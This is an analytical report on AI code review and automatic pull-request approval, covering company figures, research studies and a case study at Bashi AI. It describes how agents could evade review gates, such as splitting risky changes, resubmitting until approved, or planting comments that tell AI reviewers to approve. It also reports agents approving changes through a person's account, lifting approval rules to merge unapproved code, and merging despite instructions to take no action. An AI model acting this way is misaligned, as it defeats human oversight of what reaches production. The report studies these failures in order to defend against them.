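Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* confirms the first figure. AI evaluates 60% of the company's pull requests and approves 19.2% of the total with no human reviewer. The fall in downtime, however, comes from a nine-month effort to double the productivity of the research and development organization. Intercom credits it to shipping faster in general and doesn't isolate the effect of automatic approval.

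Intercom's direct evidence on automatic approval is a pilot of just over 100 pull requests, none of which were reverted. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, another 497 pull requests written by Claude and approved by the AI system went to production, but Intercom gives no separate revert rate for these. It reports a revert rate of 0.53% for AI-written backend code, against 5.39% for human-written code, but this compares who wrote the code rather than who approved it. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write may be unusually difficult.

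Intercom also points out that people had reviewed and approved the product changes that caused its past outages. But if people approved every change at the time, they would have approved any change that caused an outage, however good they were at reviewing.

| Source | What sorts the changes | Share approved without a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | A model that reads the change, plus fixed rules | 58% of pull requests in one repository |
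| Adams and colleagues (Meta) | Fixed rules, a risk score and a model that reads the change | 60.31% of eligible changes |
| Bates (Customer.io) | Complexity, then risk, then evidence of quality such as tests | Over 60% of pull requests |
| Intercom | Separate AI reviewers for intent, logic, safety and other concerns | 19.2% of pull requests |

All four companies measured their own systems. Customer.io reports no production incidents from more than 500 pull requests over three months, but it has no comparison group either. The shares also differ too much for an owner to use one as a benchmark. A repository of web pages probably has more harmless changes than one that handles payments, and each company defines high risk differently.

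Intercom's system won't approve large pull requests and tells authors to break them up. Smaller changes are usually easier to check and undo, but an agent could split one risky database change into six parts that each look harmless. Vercel's limit of 100 files has the same weakness. An owner can reduce this risk by classifying all the pull requests for one task together.

Intercom also mentions a goal of having AI approve more than half of its pull requests, which it says was meant to remove a bottleneck before time pressure led engineers to rubber-stamp changes. But that target gives a team a reason to loosen its rules whenever the share of automatic approvals stops growing. It would be safer to limit how many dangerous changes the system may label as safe, check that limit by sampling, and accept whatever share of automatic approvals results.

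## The case for machine review and recovery after release

Under risk tiers, people still review the changes the rule flags, and at Vercel a person approved the one change that led to both an incident and a rollback. Some engineers want to rely much less on human review. In the pipeline they propose, AI reviewers inspect each change, automated tests check how it behaves, and staged releases with fast rollbacks limit the damage from any faults they miss.

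### Monperrus's argument

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over most code review. The argument has five premises:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep colleagues aware of changes.
2. Coding agents can do all of this at least as well as people, faster and at lower cost.
3. When an agent has written the code, a human reviewer provides little real assurance.
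4. Human reviewers can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write.
5. A team should drop a check that costs more than it is worth.

The last premise is a judgment about how to run a team. The others are empirical, and Monperrus supports them with existing studies rather than new experiments.

The paper's conclusion is milder than its title, since Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. The proposal resembles risk tiers but treats more changes as routine, including bug fixes and small features in general. The online shop's discount fix would therefore probably go out on an agent's approval alone. Meta's system, by contrast, sends a change to a person unless the change passes every safety test.

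The evidence that agents review as well as people is mostly indirect. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The share of these bugs that the best system could fix rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But fixing reported bugs doesn't test whether an agent can notice a problem that no one has pointed out, which a reviewer has to do. The cited studies of AI reviewers date from 2022 and 2023. Today's models probably do better, but those studies don't measure by how much.

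Anthropic's more recent *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system. The AI reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. However, VentureBeat pointed out when the tool was released that Anthropic had published no controlled comparison with expert human reviewers.

Monperrus claims that human review gives little assurance, citing a 2015 Microsoft paper which found that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors. The paper predates coding agents. It also weakens the case for agent reviewers, because an agent that only matches human reviewers won't find many deep bugs either. In that case, a team would need good tests and fast recovery whether people or agents review the code.

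The claim about volume has better support, at least for the heaviest users of agents. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that daily merges to Anthropic's main repository grew from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes per merge, reviewing one day's merges would take more than 2,500 hours, a full day's work for more than 300 people. Few companies merge nearly that much code.

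Monperrus also says that the drawbacks of human review now outweigh its benefits. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing, and they often wait more than a day for comments on their own changes. But the paper doesn't estimate how many serious defects people would still catch after an agent had reviewed the same change. Without that estimate, cheap machine review is a weak reason to remove the human reviewer, though it is a good reason to add an AI one.

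### Machine review at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a working version of such a pipeline. Cloudflare, which provides network and security services for websites, built it for its own merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. A review has four steps:

1. Software removes files it treats as noise and sorts the change by size. A change of up to ten lines normally gets one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches security-related files, gets the full set of up to seven specialists.
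2. Each specialist examines one subject, such as security, performance or documentation, using a list of what to flag and what to ignore. It rates each finding as critical (it would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it), a warning or a suggestion.
3. A coordinator, usually running on a stronger model, merges duplicate findings and drops those that seem speculative or false. If unsure, it reads the source code.
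4. The coordinator applies fixed rules. A critical finding or a risk to production blocks the merge. Several warnings that form a pattern withdraw the system's approval, but a single warning doesn't.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. Developers often push fixes that trigger another review, so the average cost per merge request was about $3.25. Anthropic's commercial reviewer costs $15–25 per pull request and takes about 20 minutes per review, according to InfoQ (2026).

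Cloudflare doesn't publish the share of merge requests that its system blocked. Its breakdown by reviewer lists 7,425 critical findings. If each had concerned a different merge request and the coordinator had upheld them all, the system would have blocked about 15% of merge requests. The real figure is probably lower, because one merge request can have several critical findings and later reviews repeat any that the author hasn't fixed.

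Cloudflare's reviewer for general code quality made 87% of the critical findings, which are those serious enough to stop a merge. Cloudflare writes that its security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but the code quality reviewer's proportion was 8.6% by the company's own numbers.

A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass", which makes it approve the merge request whatever the AI found. This lets a team ship an urgent fix even when the model provider is down. Engineers did this 288 times in the month, or on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proud of how low that number is, but it doesn't capture every disagreement, because the system also treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged". An agent using a developer's login could presumably post either reply, so an owner who copies this design should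 accept overrides only from accounts that agents can't use.

An agent could also resubmit a change until it passes. A language model can reach different verdicts on the same code, although Monperrus calls agent reviews deterministic. If a reviewer misses a certain defect in one run out of five, at random, an agent that submits the same code three times has a 49% chance of at least one approval. Cloudflare makes this harder by giving the coordinator its earlier findings and requiring it to repeat any that remain unfixed.

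The first step removes dependency files, which Copilot's reviewer also skips. If an agent switches to a compromised version of a package, the reviewers may never see the change, so the owner needs a separate blocking check for dependencies.

Cloudflare says its AI review system isn't a replacement for human review with today's models. According to the company, the AI reviewers regularly struggle to judge whether a change suits the design of the whole system, breaks other systems that depend on it, or contains bugs that appear only with unusual timing.

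### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

A user quoted by InfoQ objected that if Claude both writes and reviews the code, this "does not even meet minimum safety standard." Monperrus partly concedes the point, because a model that tends to write a certain kind of vulnerability may also fail to recognize it, and other models from the same family may share the weakness. Monperrus recommends using several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, and requiring all of them to agree before a change goes through. Monperrus also recommends specialized models for security.

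A second reviewer helps less the more often it misses the same defects as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of defects. If their errors are independent, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%. If they always miss the same defects, together they still miss 20%.

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Share of all defects that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 defects |
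|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 4% | 40 |
| 50% | 10% | 100 |
| 80% | 16% | 160 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 20% | 200 |

Under these assumptions, a weak human reviewer could be as useful as a strong second model. If a person catches only a quarter of defects but makes errors unrelated to the first model's, the two together miss 0.20 × 0.75, or 15%. With a second model that catches 80% of defects overall but shares 80% of the first model's misses, the figure is 16%. This comparison favors the human reviewer because it ignores the person's far higher cost and assumes unrelated errors, whereas people and models probably overlook some of the same things.

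Neither Monperrus nor Cloudflare reports a measurement of this overlap. Cloudflare uses models from several companies, which may reduce it. But its specialist reviewers divide the work by subject, so many defects get only one expert review. If the performance reviewer misses a slow database query, the documentation reviewer is unlikely to find it. The coordinator can also discard a correct finding. If specialists catch 80% of defects and the coordinator wrongly drops a tenth of those findings, the system catches 72%.

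Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs, and presumably so had the colleagues who reviewed it. This is limited evidence that AI review catches some bugs that human review misses. It doesn't show what would happen without human reviewers, because the bugs they caught never caused incidents and so weren't in the test.

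A team can measure how often two reviewers miss the same defects by running each one separately on a few hundred known defects. If each misses 40 out of 200 and their errors are independent, about eight defects would get past both. If 30 get past both, the second reviewer is catching only a quarter of what the first misses. The defects should come from the agent that will write the code, because a reviewer that does well on human mistakes may do worse on mistakes made by its own underlying model.

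Requiring every reviewer to agree also blocks more good changes. Two reviewers that each wrongly object to 5% of good changes will together block nearly 10% of them if their false alarms are independent. Cloudflare prefers to approve in doubtful cases, which keeps engineers from ignoring the system but lets more defects through.

Shared errors are more dangerous when attackers can exploit them. Monperrus accepts that text hidden in a change could instruct an AI reviewer to approve it, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. A comment that fools one reviewer may well fool every reviewer running on the same model, so adding more of them would offer little protection.

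### Testing after the merge

Even a fast reviewer doesn't establish that a change works with all the others merged that day. A merge queue normally tests this before the merge. At 30,000 merges a day, though, about 21 changes go in every minute. If the tests took 20 minutes, more than 400 other changes would merge before they finished, and the tests would have checked an outdated version of the code.

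Anthropic describes how it dealt with this growth in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026). The post is mainly about Scion, which the company built to replace Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code. *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, a French report on the post, explains that hundreds or thousands of changes can merge while tests run, so Anthropic has invested in tests that run after merging and before deployment. Claude quickly repairs merged changes that conflict, according to @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*.

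Testing after the merge isn't new. Slack ran most of its tests before merging, but a last set in the deployment pipeline checked basic functions such as sending a message. Anthropic's approach relies much more on tests run after the merge.

The main release gate is then at deployment instead of the merge. The shared branch may contain broken code for a while, so the deployment gate has to accept only the exact revision that passed the tests. This arrangement reduces the danger of permission to merge but increases the danger of permission to deploy or edit the later tests. A team whose merges also deploy the change, like the one at Bashi AI, can't use it until it separates the two steps.

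Failures also become harder to trace. If the tests fail after 400 changes have merged, any of those changes could be responsible. A team can find a single faulty change in about nine rounds by testing the version halfway through, seeing which half contains the fault and repeating. Meanwhile, other agents may build on the broken code.

In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, Danjou, who runs a company that sells merge queues, argues for keeping the gate before the merge. He agrees that a queue that tests changes one at a time can't handle large numbers of agents. But he thinks the queue is the only place left where a team can decide what goes into the main branch, so he argues that teams should make it faster and let it work in parallel.

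One method is to test changes in batches. Mergify describes a queue that makes its batches larger when agents submit changes faster than it can test them. This works less well as batches grow. If 2% of changes fail and failures are independent, a batch of ten passes about 82% of the time, but a batch of 50 passes only about 36%, and the queue has to split and retest the batches that fail. Mergify's approach therefore seems practical for most companies, though perhaps not at Anthropic's volume.

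### Recovering from what gets through

Monperrus concentrates on what happens before a merge, but fast recovery may be the better reason to rely less on reviewers. Suppose a faulty discount goes to all of the shop's customers and the team takes four hours to notice and undo it. If a canary release instead sends it to 5% of customers and the pipeline rolls it back after ten minutes, the total time customers spend on the faulty version falls by a factor of 480. A reviewer who catches three-quarters of such faults would cut that time by a factor of only four on average. This advantage holds only if a monitor notices the fault and a rollback can undo the harm.

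Recovery also has to improve as teams merge more. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the company's busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as its engineers adopted AI, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion. With that many more incidents, the average incident would have to do about 60% less damage to keep total damage from rising.

Anthropic used several of these safeguards in a two-week effort to speed up claude.ai. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the fixes and monitored each deployment. Engineers put risky changes behind feature flags, which turn code on or off without a new release, and released the riskiest to employees first. They also added an automated check that fails any change that increases the number of processor instructions run by code they had already sped up. The team says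 none of the more than 3,000 merged changes caused a rollback or a customer-facing incident.

With no failures in 3,000 changes, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or up to 30 incidents a day at 30,000 merges a day. People also approved every change, so we can't conclude from this record that machine review and fast recovery are enough by themselves.

Every company discussed here still has people review at least some of its software before release. Vercel comes closest to removing that review, merging 58% of pull requests in one repository without it. Anthropic's internal Claude Tag agent merges more than half of the company's code, but Clinton writes that engineers still own "final approval". The seven people who built Scion still review every change to it, but they check what the change is meant to do instead of reading every line, according to Anthropic's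 post, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion*.

Anthropic reports that Scion needs 1/200th of the computing resources of the Git servers it replaced and retrieves code about 100 times faster. Its engineers also call it "among the most well-tested and well-defended codebases" they have worked on. These performance figures and the engineers' opinion don't show how many serious defects reached production or how quickly the team reversed them, which an owner would need to know to judge whether people can safely stop reading the code.

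## Does human review catch dangerous changes?

People who want a person to approve every release and people who would leave most code review to machines disagree about how often human reviewers stop harmful changes. The earlier cost examples assumed reviewers catch a quarter of harmful changes, but none of the studies discussed here gives a real figure.

Researchers have mostly measured whether changes were reviewed and how carefully, because these are easier to measure than whether review prevented harm. A pull request's history usually shows whether anyone reviewed it, and written comments and reading time give some idea of how careful the reviewer was. To measure prevented harm, researchers would also need to know what would have happened without review. Evidence on one of these questions is often cited as evidence on another.

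### Did anyone review the change?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review in 61.4%, comments only from AI reviewers in 22.7%, and some human participation in 15.9%.

The last figure partly reflects which repositories use agents. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in 30.1% of the 9,616 agent pull requests and 30.8% of the 5,574 human ones. In the other repositories, people took part in only about 10% of agent pull requests.

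About 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix formatting, compared with 1.6% on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues classify most other comments as human review, including "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks", so their figures probably overstate how often someone assessed the code. But they also count a pull request approved without comment as unreviewed, so they could miss cases where someone read the code carefully.

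Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied a riskier kind of change, in which one pull request alters both the application and the files that control how it is built or deployed, such as the shop's discount code and its deployment script. Their sample is 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from two datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC. Among the mixed changes made by agents, 43.1% in AIDev and 56.2% in MOSAIC received no comment or review from anyone but the author. Half of those were merged within about 30 minutes.

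Soualhi and Suleiman tested whether the deployment files affected review by pairing mixed changes with changes that altered only application code. Both changes in a pair had to come from the same agent, affect a similar part of a project, use the same family of programming languages and alter a similar number of application files. Either both or neither had to include tests. This matching keeps differences in size from distorting the comparison, but about 30% of the mixed changes had no close match and were excluded, leaving 687 pairs in AIDev and only 80 in MOSAIC.

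| Author and dataset | Pairs | Silent merges, application code only | Silent merges, application and deployment files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Humans, MOSAIC | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The two agent results point in opposite directions, and the MOSAIC one depends on a difference of 11 pull requests. We therefore can't conclude that deployment files make reviewers more or less attentive to agents' work. In this data, though, roughly half of agents' mixed changes were merged without a recorded review by anyone else, compared with about a fifth of people's.

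Soualhi and Suleiman also report that agent authorship cut the odds of review by 63.7%, based on a separate analysis of 2,232 pull requests by outside contributors, most of them unrelated to deployment. Reviewers examined 82.7% of the human-written pull requests and 63.6% of the agent-written ones, so the chance of review fell by less than a quarter. The odds fell further because they are the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed pull requests, which dropped from 4.8 to 1.7. Even the smaller drop may be an overestimate if the data count an agent's own account as an outside contributor when a maintainer gave it the task, because the maintainer may have read the result without commenting.

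The AIDev results are also weak evidence about Claude Code. GitHub doesn't supply complete file lists for very large pull requests, and this removed 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests from the dataset. The missing changes were probably large, so they may have needed review more than most. More than three-quarters of the remaining pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex.

All the agents in the study are also more than a year old. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides newer evidence from leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. It found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew, and far fewer for accounts that run fleets of agents.

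Companies may review more than public projects do, but their review rates can fall too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing about three times as many pull requests, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only 50%.

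The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Total volume had tripled, so roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human reviewer. Review at this company seems to have fallen because there was more code, not because people were reluctant to read what agents wrote.

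### Was the review careful?

People at this company also became less likely to comment on the pull requests they still reviewed. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

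Adams and colleagues report a similar problem at Meta, where in one year the amount of code per change roughly doubled and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. Each developer therefore appears to produce about three times as much code for others to check.

Reviewers may check a change carefully and approve it without comment, and the comments they do leave can be trivial. The length of a review is also hard to interpret. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The extra time and rounds could mean that reviewers were stricter or that the code was worse.

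Anthropic reports that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54% since it introduced its AI reviewer. But it doesn't define "substantive" or say how many of these comments came from people. The AI reviewer writes comments itself, so it could account for the whole increase, even if human reviewers wrote less than before. He et al. counted only human comments and found that they declined as AI review spread. Both companies could have gone through the same change and measured different parts of it.

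Anthropic adds that engineers mark less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. An engineer who ignores a doubtful finding may not mark it at all, so the unmarked findings aren't necessarily correct. The figure also excludes defects the reviewer missed.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated and changed which passages were labeled for different participants. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex passages when those passages were labeled as AI-generated. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change. Twenty of the 32 said they judged labeled and unlabeled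 code by the same criteria.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. But they reported largely the same checks for both, so their distrust seems to make them read for longer without changing how they look for mistakes.

### Did review prevent harm?

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files to make the task realistic, but chose not to count how many the participants found because they were studying attention. They also told participants that nobody would assess their performance. The experiment therefore shows where reviewers looked, but not whether they would have stopped a bad change.

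He et al. tracked reverts and follow-up fixes, and neither rose noticeably as human review declined. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But AI review expanded at the same time and newer models may have written better code, so the result doesn't show that the lost reviews were useless. They also warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

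In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched popular public repositories for pull requests that corrected an earlier merged change. They used a language model they had tested against human judgments to confirm each match. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merges had a confirmed fix. Over a shared period, the rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39.

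These defects got past whatever review took place. To calculate the share of defects that reviewers catch, we would also need to know how many they stopped before merging. Many of the fixes may also have been for minor bugs, which are weak evidence of whether review catches dangerous changes.

The same agent can do well on one measure of harm and badly on another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that maintainers reverted Codex's about half as often as human-written ones. But in the study of follow-up fixes, Codex had the highest rate of the five agents, at 5.5%. Codex also accounted for 90% of the silent merges in Soualhi and Suleiman's AIDev data. Its low revert rate could mean that the code was good, that the tasks were easy, or that nobody looked closely enough to find a reason to revert.

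Industry surveys report more alarming results, but they can't isolate the effect of review either. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Eighty-one percent said their organization had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it.

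A company counts towards the 81% if someone linked even one incident in six months to AI, and a large company may have many incidents in that time. The survey gives no incident rate for human-written code and doesn't compare reviewed changes with unreviewed ones. The 35% is also the leaders' estimate, not a test of what their engineers understood.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review, but 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. This could mean that AI code looks better in review than it is. But merging more code would produce the same pattern. If a company merges three times as many changes and each is half as likely to cause an incident, it will still have 50% more incidents.

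The same post cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, showing that merges without any review rose 31.3%. The post concludes that a third more changes now reach production "having been read by nobody", but a missing review record doesn't show that nobody read the change. The post also notes that neither company links reviewed changes to their later failures.

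The studies cited here give good measurements only of whether review happened, and even those counts miss reading that leaves no record. Their evidence on how carefully people review is indirect, and none of them measures how much harm human review prevents.

| Source | Did review happen? | Was it careful? | Did it prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Yes, if someone commented | Only the type of comment | No |
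| Soualhi and Suleiman | Yes | No | No |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Whether a person wrote a comment | Only reverts and later fixes |
| Anthropic | No | Comments, with no split between people and AI | Two examples of bugs caught by AI |
| Khojah and colleagues | Assigned by the researchers | Eye movements | No, despite planted faults |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | No | No | Only later fixes |
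| Undo, New Relic and Faros AI | Faros AI only | Leaders' opinions | Leaders' reports of incidents |

A randomized trial could measure how well human review catches dangerous changes, but the most dangerous changes are too rare for this to be practical. Suppose one unreviewed change in 5,000 does serious harm and review halves that rate. To detect the difference reliably, a company would need about 235,000 changes with review and as many without it. It would also have to leave dangerous changes unreviewed on purpose.

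Planting faults is more practical. A security team could add known defects to pull requests that can't merge, warn reviewers that this happens occasionally and count how many defects the reviewers catch. If they caught 10 out of 40, the true catch rate would probably be between 14% and 40%. That range is wide, but an owner would learn more from it than from any of the review rates above. The defects would need to include plausible agent mistakes, because reviewers who catch obvious sabotage might still miss them.

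### When missing review should block a release

The evidence doesn't justify blocking every agent change that lacks a human review, since nobody has shown how much harm those reviews would prevent. It also doesn't show that dropping them is safe. The case for blocking is much stronger for changes to the release process, because a passing result gives little independent assurance when a pull request edits the pipeline that tests it. Agents' mixed changes often do this, and 72–77% of them involved pipeline files.

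Soualhi and Suleiman recommend turning off auto-merge for changes to deployment files and requiring approval from at least one person other than the author. The developer who gave the agent the task shouldn't count as that person, for the reasons GitHub gives for its own rule. An owner could reasonably adopt this condition:

**Block any agent change that affects deployment, access permissions, release checks or other high-risk code until a person who neither wrote nor requested it has examined and approved the head revision.**

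The reviewer must have examined:

- the original request, to check that the change does what the requester wanted and nothing more;
- every changed file, including those that AI reviewers skip, and any code elsewhere that the change could affect;
- any edits to tests, pipeline files or AI reviewers' instructions that could make the change easier to pass;
- at least one piece of evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as a run against real data, which is the kind of check that engineers at Bashi AI said made their reviews matter.

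The reviewer should also be able to explain, without asking an AI, what the change does and how it could fail. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar test for AI research teams. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for selected pieces of work and halt development if those people couldn't explain the work. An owner could question reviewers about a random sample of approvals without delaying every release. An AI review, an instruction to the agent or an approval of an earlier revision shouldn't satisfy the condition.

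Human review of high-risk changes only works if there are few enough for people to read properly. At the company studied by He et al., reviewers responded to extra work mainly by approving more changes without comment. If the queue gets too long, those changes should wait, and the owner should add reviewers or have agents submit fewer high-risk changes.

A change that passes human review should still have to meet the other release conditions, because people can approve harmful changes, as one person did at Vercel. If tests with planted faults show that reviewers miss most dangerous changes, the owner should rely on other safeguards to stop those changes and keep human approval mainly to establish who accepted the risk.

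## What an approval record can prove

An owner who requires human approval must be able to check afterwards that a person gave it. When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the revision, the time and the outcome of the review. For years, companies could treat this record as evidence that a second person had accepted the change, because an account usually belonged to one person. GitHub's *3 ways to meet compliance needs without slowing down agility* (2023) praised payment-card guidance for describing separation of duties in terms of functions and accounts instead of people. Coding agents make the record weaker evidence, because an agent logged in as a developer can submit an approval that looks like the developer's own.

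Manji measured how often this happened at Bashi AI, whose engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers. The study covers the 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, while it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. From 3 October, every change to the main branch needed a passing required check and an approval from an account other than the author's. Excluding those from a bot that updates dependencies, all 263 merges into main after that date met the rule. But 71 of them (27%) met it only because an agent had submitted an approval through Manji's account.

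### Two accounts, but perhaps no person

Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all using Manji's GitHub account because they had none of their own. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts. Each of the 71 pull requests came from an engineer's account, and 57 had a label showing that an agent had worked on them. One of Manji's sessions then approved each pull request from Manji's account, usually through a script that first confirmed that the tests had passed. These approvals satisfied the rule because it required only that the author and approver have different accounts.

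A person may still have decided to accept many of these changes. Manji sometimes made the decision and had a session submit it, and sometimes left the decision to a session told to look for faults. Both produce the same record, and Manji did not note which was which. Chung and Hassan point out a similar limit in public repositories, where a thirty-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review can leave identical events in the log.

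Agents may also have submitted more than 71 of the approvals. An engineer's account approved the other 192 merges, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and at least one engineer used agents to draft reviews.

Manji could identify the 71 approvals only by matching GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so someone who asked the same question in December would have found 263 ordinary approvals. Keeping a note of each decision would have taken little effort, since 71 in two weeks is about five a day.

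### The gate test

Manji's test uses GitHub's records to check each merge again, without assuming that GitHub enforced the rule:

1. Find the pull request's head revision at the time of the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that revision, submitted before the merge by an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review, and nobody may have dismissed it.
3. Find every run of the required check on that revision that started before the merge, and take the one that started last. It must have succeeded and finished before the merge.
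4. Pass the merge only if it meets both conditions.

Two pull requests from 14 October show how this works.

| | Pull request 1337 | Pull request 1344 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's approval | 17:51:59 | Between 17:05 and 17:15 |
| Did the approval cover the merged revision? | Yes | No, the code changed at 17:16:47 |
| Required check on the merged revision | Ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30 and passed | Started at 17:27:29 and passed |
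| Merge | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Pull request 1344 fails both conditions. An agent had merged other code into its branch nine seconds earlier, so the engineer had approved a version that was no longer current. The check on the new version started more than ten minutes after the merge. It eventually passed, but nobody could have relied on that result when the merge happened.

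Every merge should pass this test when GitHub enforces the rule, so the test mainly finds merges where the rule was not enforced. Before 28 September, when administrators could merge without approval, 103 of 391 merges passed. The required check had succeeded on 379 of the 391, so most failures were due to a missing or outdated approval. Over the next five days, 41 of 59 merges passed.

The test counts only the last run before the merge, so a change can fail the check four times and still pass the test if the fifth run succeeds. Manji ran the test once, for the study. Checking all 786 pull requests takes roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough that an owner could run the test every night.

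### How changes got around the gate

Manji's account could both approve changes and switch off the rule that required approval. On 25 September, one agent extended the rule to administrators, and about an hour later another agent lifted it. That agent and its helpers merged nine unapproved pull requests, then restored the rule.

On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During emergency security work that began the next day, scripts lifted the approval rule for administrators before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. In all, 17 changes entered main or production without prior approval between 28 September and 2 October. Thirteen were approved later, and four were never approved. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, so an owner who checked it before and after one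 of these merges would have found the rule in force both times.

Written instructions didn't reliably prevent unapproved actions. In August, Manji started an agent for research and told it to report back without taking any action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Manji found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

A different failure occurred on 1 October, while the rule was off and the team's merge script was the only safeguard. After a failed job ran again, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the required check's result. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests, which the company's change log recorded as passing. Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. The changes may have been harmless, because the failing test depended on the date and was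 also failing on main, but the log was wrong. The script now reads the required check on the head revision.

An agent could also create a false pass directly. GitHub lets any person or program with write access set the result of any status check, unless the owner names the one app whose results count. An owner whose agents can write to the repository should name that app.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

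Pull request 1344 was one of eight in a stack, a chain of pull requests in which each one builds on the branch of the one below. Agents had divided a redesign of the product's interface across the stack. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review on each. The agent coordinating the work then merged the top seven in 58 seconds, one after another, each into the branch below it.

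Each merge changed the code in the pull request below it, leaving that pull request with a head revision that nobody had approved and no check had tested. Six of the seven merges went ahead in that state. The checks on those six started about 8 to 11 minutes later, and all passed. GitHub blocked none of the merges because the company had protected only the main and production branches.

The gate did work when the combined change of 1,325 lines across 56 files reached main through pull request 1337. GitHub discarded the engineer's earlier approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the required check passed before the merge. Manji therefore doesn't count the six as violations. An auditor reading the history would still find seven merges by the technical lead, six of them based on approvals for different code. The engineer approved the combined version 34 minutes after the agent assembled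 it, but nothing shows how much of that time the engineer spent reading it.

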